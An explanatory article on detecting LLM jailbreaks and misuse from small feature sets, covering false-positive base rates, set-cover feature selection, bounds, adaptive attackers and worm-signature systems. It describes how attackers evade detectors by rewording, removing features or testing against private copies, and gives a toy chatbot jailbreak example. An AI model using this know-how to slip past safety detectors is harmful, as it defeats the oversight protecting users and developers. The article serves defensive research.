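# Detecting new jailbreaks and other misuse from small sets of features when attackers adapt

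## What the detection problem is

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Its developers also train it to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware. A jailbreak is an input written to make the model help with such a request anyway. Misuse is any use of a model for a harmful purpose, with or without a jailbreak. Kumari, in the newspaper guide *Explained*, attributes models' weakness to jailbreaks to a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful ones. Safety training cannot anticipate every phrasing of a request, and people keep finding phrasings that it missed.

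Because models don't always refuse harmful requests, developers add detectors, software that sorts traffic into attacks and harmless use. Some detectors check the input before the model answers. Others check the output, often with a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify text as harmful or harmless. A third kind uses the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes an input. A small classifier trained on activations is called a probe. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, detectors that use internal signals need full access to the model and are often more accurate, while detectors that use inputs and outputs are easier to deploy.

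A misuse detector faces both variants of known attacks and new types of attack. Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt for children, with a chatbot that may give hints but must refuse to name the room that holds the treasure. One morning a visitor types that she designed the hunt and needs to check the answer, and the chatbot tells her. The museum saves her message as a known attack. The next day a man types that he is the new caretaker and has to dust the treasure. His message is a variant of hers because it uses the same trick in different words. On the third day a girl tries a new type of attack. She doesn't claim to be anyone, but asks for a short rhyme about every room except the one with the treasure, and works out the answer from which room is missing.

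A detector that searches for the words "designed the hunt" stops only the first visitor. One that checks whether the writer claims to work at the museum also stops the caretaker, even though nobody at the museum had seen his message before. Neither detector catches the rhymes. To stop the girl, the museum would need to measure something else, perhaps whether the chatbot's answer leaves only one room unmentioned.

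### Features, scores and error rates

A feature is a measurable property of an input, or of the model's internal state while it processes the input. Examples include the user's claimed job and the number of times a word occurs. There can be many thousands of possible features. A compact feature set is a small number of them that a selection algorithm or a person picks for the detector to rely on. Its coverage is the share of known attacks on which at least one of its features fires.

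Most detectors combine their features into a single score and flag every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

- The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Lowering the threshold raises both the share of attacks the detector catches and the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. The usual procedure is to choose a maximum false positive rate, say 5%, run the detector on a sample of harmless inputs, and set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed.

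People get these definitions wrong even though they look simple. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers on intrusion detection (spotting break-ins from network or computer activity) that computed the "false alarm rate" by several incompatible formulas. Some of the formulas counted missed attacks, which raise no alarm. One review then compared the resulting numbers side by side.

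The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output despite the defence. To succeed, an attempt must pass the detector and get the model to comply. If 80% of attempts would make the undefended model comply and the detector flags 90% of attempts, about 8% succeed, provided that the detector misses effective and ineffective attempts equally often. But a detector could have a high true positive rate even if it mostly flagged attempts that the model would have refused anyway.

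### One attack in ten thousand

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests there are 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 95. There are also 999,900 harmless requests, of which it flags 9,999. That makes about 105 false alarms for each real one. In general, if p is the share of attacks in the traffic,

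share of flags that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Here the share comes to about 0.9%.

Catching a larger share of attacks barely reduces the number of false alarms per true alarm, which would still be 100 with a perfect true positive rate. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would reduce it to about 10.5.

The base-rate argument predates language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm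 went off. Erbacher later estimated that a network that took in 2.5 terabytes a day and wrongly flagged 0.37% of its packets would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift.

The proportion of alarms that are false depends on how common attacks are, which differs from service to service. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one attack per hundred harmless inputs. A detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate then raises 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so about half of its alarms are false. A chatbot service can block flagged requests automatically instead of sending them to a human analyst, but at a 1% false positive rate, a service with ten million harmless requests a day would turn away 100,000 of them.

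A false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the tester used. Zhang and Zhao's team point to harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested the team's detector, MTK, on four small open models. MTK follows how a prompt's nearest neighbours among a set of reference prompts change from layer to layer. With the threshold set for 5% false positives on curated instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. Setting the threshold on real traffic brought false positives back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 it also cut average detection across twelve types of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0%.

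### What the area under the curve hides

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

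AUROC averages over false positive rates that no operator would accept. On Llama-3, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of that family at a 5% false positive budget. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. At a 1% budget, none of the four internal detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model, averaged across the twelve families. AUROC is therefore close to useless as a measure of protection, though it is still useful for comparing how well two detectors rank inputs.

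### Three tests that people confuse

The easiest test uses new examples of known attacks. The tester shuffles a collection of attacks, trains the detector on one part and tests it on the rest, so that every type of attack appears in both. In the museum example, the tester would train it on some claims to be a designer or a caretaker and test it on other claims of the same two kinds.

Testing on a held-out family is harder because the tester leaves a whole type of attack out of training and uses it only for the test. In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish training data that contains all, some or none of the attack templates in the test. In the last case, the detector learns only from harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones. They consider this the realistic case because new templates keep appearing, and a detector trained on old ones can end up recognising little besides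 those templates.

An average detection rate across attack families can hide a family that the detector misses entirely, and fixing that gap may reduce detection of other families. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the missed family to MTK's reference prompts on Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the target family too, and the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%.

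Neither test includes an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who knows the detector's design or observes its decisions and changes inputs in response. Zhang and Zhao's team gave such an attacker full knowledge of several existing detectors, and the true positive rate of one fell to near zero. They report that MTK's rate on the model Vicuna held at 85% against an attack aimed at MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues also tested MTK on Vicuna, but their attackers knew nothing of the detector and only submitted published jailbreaks. MTK caught 2.6% of one family of these. The two studies used different thresholds, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to show that a detector that withstands one adaptive attack can still miss attacks already in circulation.

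Many published evaluations skip the adaptive test or do it badly. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged that the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do, was at least partly inappropriate in more than half of them.

### What an attacker knows and can change

The weakest attacker knows nothing about the detector and reuses jailbreaks that others have published. An attacker who can see the detector's decisions can keep rewording an input until it passes. One who can see its scores learns more, because they show whether a change helped even when the input still failed. An attacker who knows the full design can test inputs on a private copy and send only the version that works.

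The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses broader categories. Its black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it and receive labels or confidence scores. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses but not their weights. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers where possible, on the old principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The attacker's effort also matters, because a detector that withstands ten attempts may fail when the attacker makes ten thousand.

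Evasion means changing a harmful input so that the detector passes it but it still does its harm. The attacker can add, remove or replace features. The museum's caretaker could surround his request with chatter about dinosaurs, drop the word "treasure", or say that his father works there, but the changed message must still get him the answer. Some features are conserved, meaning that changing them on their own breaks the attack.

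*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) distinguishes two reasons why a detector fails, only one of which retraining can fix. Sometimes the evasive input falls in a region where the training data were sparse, and retraining on examples of such input fixes the problem. In other cases the attacker can give a malicious file exactly the same feature values as a harmless one, so no learning algorithm can use those features to tell the two files apart.

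### Why defenders want few features

One reason to use few features is speed, since a detector has to run on every request. Lin and colleagues argue for a small classifier that decides during a single pass through the model, preferably in its early layers. They call it infeasible to have a second language model judge each request. That is probably too strong, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built classifiers that check both prompts and answers, but such checks do add computation. A detector with few features also needs few labelled attacks to train on. Each feature adds at least one weight to estimate, and the defender may have only one example of a new jailbreak.

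A person can also read through a list of ten features and judge whether each makes sense. Arp and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. The web address of Google's store was among the five features that counted most towards "harmless", so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. When the malware came from Google's store too, the true positive rate for one standard set of features fell from 96.4% to 84.6%.

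A detector that uses few features may leave an attacker few things to change. Arp and colleagues warn that such a model may be easier to evade than one designed with attackers in mind. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) provides early evidence for this. Evasive changes fooled its malware-detecting network about 62% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of features, that rate rose in most cases, reaching 99% in the worst case. A few of the reduced networks became somewhat harder to fool, but not consistently. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) also starts from a preliminary finding that selecting features can make a classifier less secure. However, the 2016 experiment used simple methods to cut features, so it doesn't show how a small set would perform if the defender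 chose each feature because attackers find it hard to change.

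## Choosing a few features that cover the known attacks

To build a small feature set, a defender needs a collection of known attacks, a sample of harmless inputs and a large pool of candidate features. Each candidate fires on some of the attacks and usually on a few harmless inputs. In the simplest design, the detector flags an input if at least one chosen feature fires. The defender wants the fewest features that together fire on every known attack, which is an example of the set cover problem in computer science.

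Trying every combination is impractical because there are about 2.5 × 10^27 ways to choose eight features from a pool of 10,000. Finding the smallest cover is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Defenders therefore use a fast method whose covers are provably not too much larger than the smallest.

### The greedy algorithm

The greedy algorithm picks the feature that fires on the most attacks not yet covered, marks those attacks as covered, and repeats until every attack is covered.

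Suppose the museum with the treasure hunt has saved six messages that tricked its chatbot, and has four features to choose from.

| Attack | F1: claims a museum job | F2: says it is urgent | F3: asks for a rhyme | F4: asks for a list of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | | | yes |
| 2 | yes | | | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | | |
| 4 | yes | yes | | |
| 5 | | yes | yes | |
| 6 | | | yes | yes |

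F1 covers four attacks, more than any other feature, so the algorithm picks it first. Of the two remaining attacks, 5 and 6, F2 covers only 5 and F4 covers only 6. F3 covers both, so the algorithm picks it and stops. Two features is the minimum here because no single feature covers all six attacks.

The algorithm doesn't always find the minimum, but it can't miss it by much. Suppose the smallest cover of m attacks has c features. At any stage, those c features together cover all the attacks still on the list, so at least one of them covers at least 1/c of the list. The greedy choice does at least as well. After t steps, the number of uncovered attacks is therefore at most

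m(1 − 1/c)^t ≤ m e^(−t/c),

which falls to 1 when t reaches c ln m. Chekuri (2018), in *CS 583*, a set of lecture notes, proves that the algorithm never needs more than c(ln m + 1) features. For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7.9 times the minimum.

A defender may instead have a fixed budget of k features and want to cover as many attacks as possible. By similar reasoning, each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current coverage and the best coverage possible with k features. After k picks, the coverage is at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best. This fraction is always more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best eight features cover 950 attacks out of 1,000, eight greedy picks cover at least 624.

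Chekuri also gives an example in which the algorithm does badly. Two features cover seven attacks each, with no overlap, so together they cover all 14. Three other features cover eight, four and two attacks, also with no overlap, and each takes half of its attacks from each group of seven. The algorithm first picks the feature that covers eight. Each of the original two would then add only three attacks, so it picks the feature that covers four, and finally the one that covers two. It ends with three features instead of two. In a version with 1,022 attacks, it picks nine features when two would be enough.

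Feige's *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* proves that, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor noticeably below ln m.

### Paying for false positives

So far, the penalty for using a feature has been the same whether it fires on one harmless input in a million or one in ten. To account for false positives, the defender can give each feature a penalty equal to its false positive rate. The detector's false positive rate is at most the sum of its features' penalties, and lower if several features fire on the same harmless inputs.

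The greedy algorithm then picks the feature with the lowest false positive rate per newly covered attack. Say one feature covers 60 new attacks at a false positive rate of 0.3%, and another covers 20 at 0.05%. That is 0.005 percentage points per attack for the first and 0.0025 for the second, so the algorithm picks the second.

Young (2008) explains in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms* that the greedy cover's total weight is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/q times the lowest possible, where q is the largest number of attacks that any one feature covers. If q is 100, the factor is about 5.2, which may be too loose to reassure an operator. For example, if the best cover has a total weight of 0.2%, the guarantee allows the greedy cover a total weight of just over 1%.

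Adding up prices counts a harmless input twice if two features fire on it. Marchand and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *The Set Covering Machine*, avoid this by scoring each candidate as

usefulness = newly covered attacks − p × newly flagged harmless inputs,

where the defender chooses the penalty p. If the detector already flags a harmless input, another feature that fires on it incurs no further penalty. An infinite p bars every feature that fires on any harmless training input. The defender can also stop after a set number of features and leave some attacks uncovered, which makes sense if the last few are mislabelled or so odd that each would need a feature of its own.

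### Ranking, shrinking and separating

Many defenders don't solve a covering problem at all. They rank features by mutual information, which measures how much learning whether a feature fires reduces uncertainty about whether an input is an attack. For a feature F and a label Y, it is

I(F; Y) = Σ P(f, y) log [P(f, y) / (P(f) P(y))],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of firing or not and attack or harmless. It is zero if the feature fires equally often on both kinds of input. Bach (2023), in *Finding Optimal Diverse Feature Sets with Alternative Feature Selection*, classes it among the filters that assess each feature independently.

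Scoring each feature independently is a weakness because it ignores overlap between features. If none of the museum's four features fires on a harmless message, ranking by mutual information puts them in order of coverage. F1 comes first, F2 and F4 tie for second, and F3 comes last. Pairing F1 with either F2 or F4 misses one attack, 5 or 6, whereas F1 and F3 together catch every attack. Some filters correct for this by subtracting from each feature's score a measure of how much it repeats what other features already provide.

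L1 regularisation selects features during training. The classifier gives each feature a weight, and training minimises

prediction loss + λ(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wN|).

The L1 penalty grows by λ for each unit a weight moves away from zero, however small the weight. A feature's weight therefore stays at exactly zero unless using the feature reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. A larger λ leaves fewer features. Unlike a ranking, L1 selects features jointly, so it tends to drop one that adds little to the others. Of two features that fire on nearly the same attacks, it often keeps only the one that fits the training data slightly better. Neither L1 nor mutual information favours conserved features over ones that an attacker can easily drop, though some selection methods add a separate score for resistance to evasion.

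Logical Analysis of Data, which Peter Hammer introduced in 1986, instead requires a set of features that together distinguish every known attack from every known harmless input. Such a set is called a support set. *SSIDS* (Das, Gangopadhyay and Zhou, 2020) uses this method to detect intrusions into computer networks. It first converts measurements into yes-or-no features, such as whether a value is at least 2.45, and then looks for a support set among them. A support set is minimal if removing any one feature would leave some known attack and some known harmless input with the same values on all the remaining features.

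Finding the smallest support set is also a set cover problem, but the items to cover are pairs of one attack and one harmless input. A feature covers a pair if its value differs between the two. With 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless inputs, there are ten million pairs. Some rule that uses only the features in a support set can separate the training data perfectly, but it may still miss new attacks.

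Das and colleagues next combine the features into patterns, such as "the first measurement is at least 2.45 and the second at least 1.85". Each pattern must match a minimum number of attacks and no harmless inputs. Once a pattern covers an attack, their algorithm deletes that attack, so most attacks end up with a single pattern. This keeps the patterns short and easy to read, but an attacker who avoids that one pattern will probably escape the detector.

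### Why a small cover catches new attacks

Covering every known attack is, by itself, weak evidence that a set of features will catch new ones. A defender with 1,000 known attacks could use 1,000 features that each check for the exact text of one attack, and catch nothing new. Covering the same attacks with eight features is better evidence, because eight features are unlikely to fit 1,000 attacks by chance.

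The argument needs two assumptions. The known attacks and the new ones must be independent draws from the same source, and the defender must have fixed the pool of N features before seeing any of them. Take one particular group of k features, and suppose that it misses more than a fraction ε of the attacks from that source. The chance that it nonetheless covers all m known attacks is less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

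However, the defender searched through many groups, and one of the bad ones may have been lucky. There are at most N^k groups of k features. The chance that any bad group covers all m attacks is therefore at most N^k e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives

ε = (k ln N + ln(1/d)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − d, every group of k features that covers all m known attacks misses at most a fraction ε of new attacks, no matter how the defender found the group.

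With N = 10,000, m = 1,000 and d = 0.05, the bound on the share of attacks missed is about 7.7% for eight features. For 200 features it is about 185%, which is useless because no detector can miss more than 100% of attacks. N^k overcounts the possible groups because it treats the same features in a different order as a new group. An exact count lowers the bound to 6.6% for eight features and 98% for 200, which is still useless.

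The size of the pool affects the bound much less than the number of features chosen from it. Increasing the pool from 10,000 features to a million raises the bound for eight features only from 7.7% to 11.4%. Doubling the number of known attacks halves the bound. If the defender settles on eight features only after looking at the attacks, the probability d must be divided among all the numbers of features the defender might have chosen, but one way of dividing it raises the bound only from 7.7% to 8.1%.

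A defender who can't find the smallest cover can use the greedy algorithm and still get a useful bound from the same formula. If some pair of features covers all 1,000 attacks, the greedy algorithm finds a cover of at most 15 features, and the bound is then about 14%.

A similar calculation applies to false positives. If none of the eight features fires on any of M harmless inputs, the false positive rate is at most about 76.7/M with 95% probability. Bounding the rate at 0.1% this way would take roughly 77,000 harmless inputs, which a busy service can collect far more easily than 77,000 attacks.

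Marchand and Shawe-Taylor needed a different bound because they built their features from the training examples. Each feature checks whether an input lies within a certain distance of a stored example, so the pool of features isn't fixed in advance. Their argument relies on being able to reconstruct the detector from a few stored examples. The remaining examples weren't used to define it, so they can serve as a test.

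Marchand and Shawe-Taylor compared the set covering machine with support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. None of their data concerned attacks. On records of 683 breast cancer cases, the set covering machine used one stored example and made 16 errors, while the support vector machine stored about 58 examples and made 19. On 653 credit records, a version of the set covering machine that had to classify every training example correctly used 124 features on average and made 225 errors. When they allowed some training errors, four features were enough and the errors fell to 194, close to the support vector machine's 190. They chose the settings for both methods by looking at the test results, so all these figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

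The results support the idea that a small set can generalise as well as a large one, but they also show how conservative such bounds are. For the breast cancer data, the bound was 109 errors, compared with 16 in the test. For the credit data, the bound was 570 errors out of 653.

### What an adaptive attacker breaks

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption that new attacks come from the same source as the old ones. Once the museum's chatbot starts refusing anyone who claims a museum job, visitors stop making the claim. The bound still holds for the kind of message the museum collected, but people no longer send that kind. The miss rate on the messages they now send could be 100%, however many old examples the museum has.

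The independence assumption often fails even without an adaptive attacker. If 1,000 saved jailbreaks all come from ten templates, the defender has closer to ten independent examples than 1,000. With m = 10, the formula gives a bound far above 1, which is uninformative. If each family counts as one example, a defender with a pool of 10,000 features and a cover of eight would need 767 families to push the bound on the share of new families missed below 10%. Even then, the bound would hold only if the new families came from the same source as the old ones.

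Theorists have also studied how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make when the data has no fixed source. A defender can prepare for a specific kind of change, such as an attacker removing a limited number of features.

### Covering each attack more than once

A minimal cover is a poor defence against attackers who remove features. In the museum's greedy cover, attacks 1 to 4 trigger only F1, and attacks 5 and 6 trigger only F3. A visitor can get any of these attacks past the detector by removing one feature. For example, the caretaker can stop mentioning his job, and the girl can ask for prose instead of a rhyme.

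If the museum uses all four features, every attack triggers exactly two of them, so a visitor who avoids triggering one still triggers the other. Using all four also produces more false positives. If each feature fires on 0.5% of harmless messages, F1 and F3 together flag at most 1% of them, and all four flag at most 2%.

If at least r chosen features fire on each known attack, the detector still catches every known attack after any r − 1 features are removed. The greedy algorithm only has to keep each attack on the list until r chosen features fire on it. The defender can also set a higher r for the most dangerous attacks. Young notes that even then, an efficient algorithm can find a cover whose size is within a factor proportional to log m of the smallest.

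Covering every attack twice can take fewer than twice as many features as covering each once. Suppose there are three attacks, and three features that each cover a different pair of them. Any two of the features cover every attack at least once, and all three cover every attack twice. Double coverage is impossible if only one feature in the candidate pool fires on a given attack.

The museum could instead flag a message only if at least two of its four features fire. This rule catches all six known attacks, and if the features fire independently on harmless messages, the false positive rate drops to about 0.015%. But each attack triggers exactly two features, so removing either one lets the attack through. To require t features and still catch every known attack after any s are removed, a defender must choose features so that each attack triggers at least t + s of them.

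F2 and F4 together would also have covered all six attacks, so the museum effectively has two detectors with no features in common. Bach tested several methods for finding such alternatives on 30 data sets. The alternative sets could predict well, but their quality tended to fall as Bach required more sets or less overlap between them. When the requirements were strict enough, no valid alternative existed. How many backup sets a defender can have therefore depends on how many useful features the data contain.

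Backup features also work only if the attacker has to make a separate change to remove each one. Suppose one feature checks for the word "caretaker" and another checks whether the writer claims a museum job. The man who says he is the new caretaker triggers both, but he can remove both by deleting one phrase, so it would be a mistake to count him as covered twice.

### Training for missing features

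Repeated coverage treats all features alike, but most detectors give them different weights. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) train a weighted detector assuming that an adversary will delete up to K features from each input by setting their values to zero, choosing the deletions that do the most damage.

Two hypothetical attacks both score 9 against a threshold of 6. In the first, five features contribute 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Deleting the largest leaves a score of 4, so the attack passes. In the second, they contribute 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Deleting any one leaves at least 7, so the detector still flags the attack. The method pushes the detector towards the second arrangement.

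Write x for an input's feature values, w for the weights, and y for its label, which is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless input. An ordinary support vector machine charges each training example a loss of max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero when the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. A feature j helps the correct classification by y w_j x_j. The most damaging deletion removes the K features with the largest such contributions. If their sum is s, the loss becomes

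max(0, 1 − y w·x + s).

Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights. Because s depends on the weights, the adversary's best deletions change as training proceeds. Globerson and Roweis rewrite the training problem, including the adversary's choices, as a single quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. It is larger than the ordinary training problem because the number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of features. They considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

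Repeated coverage is a special case of the same idea. If every feature has weight 1 and the detector flags inputs that score at least 1, it still flags an attack after any K features are deleted exactly when at least K + 1 features fire on that attack.

The method did best in a simulation with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As the researchers deleted that feature from more test examples, the ordinary detector's error rate rose while the new method's stayed roughly constant. They also tested the method on two email collections after training on only 50 messages. On a public collection with 57 features, it made fewer errors than the ordinary detector even with nothing deleted. On one researcher's own mail, with 185 features, it did better until about 20 features were missing. Beyond that, both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class.

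These tests were easier than the situation the method was designed for, so they are only weak evidence of how well it handles attackers, though they are good evidence of how well it handles missing data. Globerson and Roweis describe spam filtering as a game between filters and spammers, but they deleted features from the test messages at random. They also chose K using separate messages with the same number of random deletions, which a defender facing a real spammer couldn't do.

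The adversary in the model also differs from a real attacker in that it deletes features from harmless inputs as well as from attacks. People with harmless requests have no reason to disguise them, so this makes training more pessimistic than necessary. Unlike a real attacker, the adversary also can't add features. Adding features never helps an attacker against a detector that flags any input on which a chosen feature fires, but it can help against a weighted detector in which some features count as evidence that an input is harmless.

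*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* deals with corrupted features as well as missing ones. It offers two training methods, one based on linear programming and the other on a modified Perceptron, a simple algorithm that adjusts its weights after individual examples. Both lines of work conflict with the goal of keeping the feature set small. An L1 penalty concentrates the weight on a few features, so each deletion does more damage. Penalising the largest weight instead spreads the weight across many features, but the defender then has to measure all of them.

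Choosing K, the number of features the defender assumes an attacker can delete, is also difficult. If K is too small, a real attacker can delete one more. If K is as large as the number of features that fire on an attack, the imagined attacker can delete them all, leaving no sign of the attack to train on. A sensible value depends on how many features an attacker can remove while the attack still works, which the defender can't learn from the training data.

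## Worm signatures learned from captured samples

A network worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, often by exploiting a flaw in server software. Its author can rewrite most of what the worm sends, but not the parts that trigger the flaw. In the early 2000s, researchers tried to find those parts automatically by comparing captured copies of a worm.

Intrusion detection systems of the time searched network traffic for signatures, byte strings taken from earlier attacks. Experts wrote most signatures by hand, hours or days after a worm appeared. A few systems automated the job by looking for one long string that every copy of a worm contained. A polymorphic worm would defeat these systems because it encrypts its code under a new key each time it spreads and scrambles the short routine that decrypts it. Two copies may therefore have no long string in common. Virus writers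 already used this technique routinely, and worm writers could easily copy it.

### Why some bytes stay fixed

*Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) argues that even a perfectly scrambled worm usually needs some fixed bytes. A virus can vary all of its bytes because a user or another program runs the infected file, but a worm has to make a server run it. First the worm needs the words or codes that lead the server to the flawed part of its program, such as the "GET" that opens a request for a web page. Then it typically overwrites an address in the server's memory with one that makes the server jump to the worm's code, and few addresses work. For the CodeRed worm, only six would have worked across two releases of Windows 2000.

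Such bytes are conserved features. Newsome and colleagues examined more than 15 known flaws and found that nearly all of them required some fixed bytes. They also ran a publicly available scrambling tool 100 times on the same code and found several strings that appeared in every output. A better tool could remove those strings, so they designed Polygraph to work without them.

The fixed strings are short, and many also occur in harmless traffic. In one web worm, the longest string that all copies shared was an ordinary part of a web request and appeared in 92.5% of harmless traffic. The best single string was two bytes of the overwritten address, and even that appeared by chance in harmless requests. Polygraph therefore combines several strings into one signature.

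### Three kinds of signature

Polygraph takes a pool of suspicious flows and a pool of harmless ones, where a flow is the data sent over one connection. Another program sorts the flows into the two pools and may misclassify some. Polygraph then extracts tokens, which in the experiments were strings of at least two bytes that occurred in at least three suspicious flows. It ignores a string such as "TTP" if it occurs only inside a longer token such as "HTTP".

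The simplest signature is a conjunction, which consists of all the tokens that occur in every suspicious flow. It matches any flow that contains all of these tokens, in any order.

An ordered signature also requires the tokens to appear in a fixed sequence. To find the sequence, Polygraph lines up the flows, adding 1 point for each matching byte and subtracting 0.8 for each gap between matches. Suppose two flows both contain the unbroken string "two", and both contain the letters o, n, e and z in that order but with other bytes between them. The scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the unbroken string scores 3, so Polygraph picks "two". That is the better signature because it would match only about one in 17,000 random 1,000-byte strings, while the scattered letters would match about 55% of them.

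The third kind is a weighted signature, based on a naive Bayes classifier. Each token gets the score

log (share of suspicious flows that contain it / share of harmless flows that contain it),

and the signature matches a flow if its tokens' scores add up to more than a threshold. Polygraph sets the threshold to miss as few suspicious flows as possible without exceeding a chosen false positive rate on the harmless pool. A worm can then lack some of the tokens and still trigger the signature.

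### Three samples were enough

No polymorphic worms were circulating, so Newsome and colleagues made their own from three real exploits. Two attacked web servers and one attacked a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. They put random values in every byte that could vary. For harmless web traffic, they trained on 45,111 flows recorded over five days at a research laboratory and tested on 125,301 flows from ten later days. For DNS, they used 500,000 flows for training and a million for testing, all recorded at one server on one day.

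The table gives the false positive rates for two of the worms. None of these signatures missed a single worm.

| Signature | Web worm | DNS worm |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.3279% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Ordered | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Weighted | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

On the web worm, the ordered signature wrongly flagged one flow out of 125,301, the conjunction flagged three, and the weighted signature about ten. The weighted signature did no better than the best single string because the two address bytes alone scored above the threshold.

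Polygraph found the correct signature in every trial where it had at least three samples of a worm. With only two, its signatures missed all other copies of the worm, because they included strings that the two samples shared by chance.

Polygraph could also produce working signatures when the suspicious pool contained harmless flows. For conjunctions and ordered signatures, it first groups similar flows. Each flow starts as its own group, and Polygraph repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature would match the fewest harmless flows. With five worm samples among 50 harmless flows, both kinds of signature still caught every worm, though that much noise also produced some extra signatures that matched harmless web traffic. Weighted signatures failed completely once more than 80% of the pool was harmless, because they use only tokens that occur in at least a fifth of the pool.

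These results are excellent, but the training and test worms came from the same generator, which is the easiest kind of test. Random filler also helps the learner because it rarely produces misleading patterns. When the researchers limited each of about 900 filler bytes to one of two values, the samples shared many more strings by chance. Conjunctions and ordered signatures then needed many more samples, while weighted signatures remained accurate.

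### Choosing tokens greedily

*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) replaced the grouping step with a greedy choice of tokens. A flow matches a Hamsa signature only if it contains all of the signature's tokens, so each new token can only reduce the number of matching flows. The aim is to exclude harmless flows while still matching the worms, whereas the greedy algorithm for covering known attacks adds features to catch more attacks.

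At each step, Hamsa adds the token that leaves the signature matching as many suspicious flows as possible, choosing only from tokens that would bring the signature's false positive rate below a limit. In the experiments, the limit was 15% for the first token and halved with each further token, up to 15 tokens. Hamsa then scores the signature from each step, rewarding coverage and penalizing false positives, and outputs the one with the highest score.

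The limits also bound how many worms the signature can miss. Suppose that the suspicious pool contains 80 worms and 20 harmless flows, and that the limits for five tokens are 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%. A token that the worm can't do without would keep every worm still matching. If Hamsa picks a different token, that token must keep at least as many flows in total, so it can lose a worm only by keeping a harmless flow instead. At the first step at most 20% of the 20 harmless flows can match, at the second at most 8%, and so on. The five steps together lose at most 35% of 20, or seven worms, which is 8.75% of the 80. In general, if α is the share of worms in the pool and σ is the sum of the limits,

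share of worms missed ≤ σ(1 − α)/α.

The guarantee requires the worm's own tokens to be rare enough in normal traffic to meet the limits. It also requires the harmless flows in the suspicious pool to resemble normal traffic, so an attacker who can add crafted flows to the pool breaks the guarantee.

Hamsa caught all 5,000 test copies of each of five synthetic worms. On 16 gigabytes of normal traffic, the signatures for three of the worms produced no false positives. The other two worms came from publicly available scrambling tools, and their signatures had false positive rates of 0.06% and 0.18%. Ten samples were enough for the first three, even with 20% noise. Li and colleagues recommend about 100 for the other two, because a string that is common but not essential to the worm could appear in every sample of a small pool. In one case, a signature required the letters "ER", which occurred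 in 95% of the worms, so it missed the other 5%.

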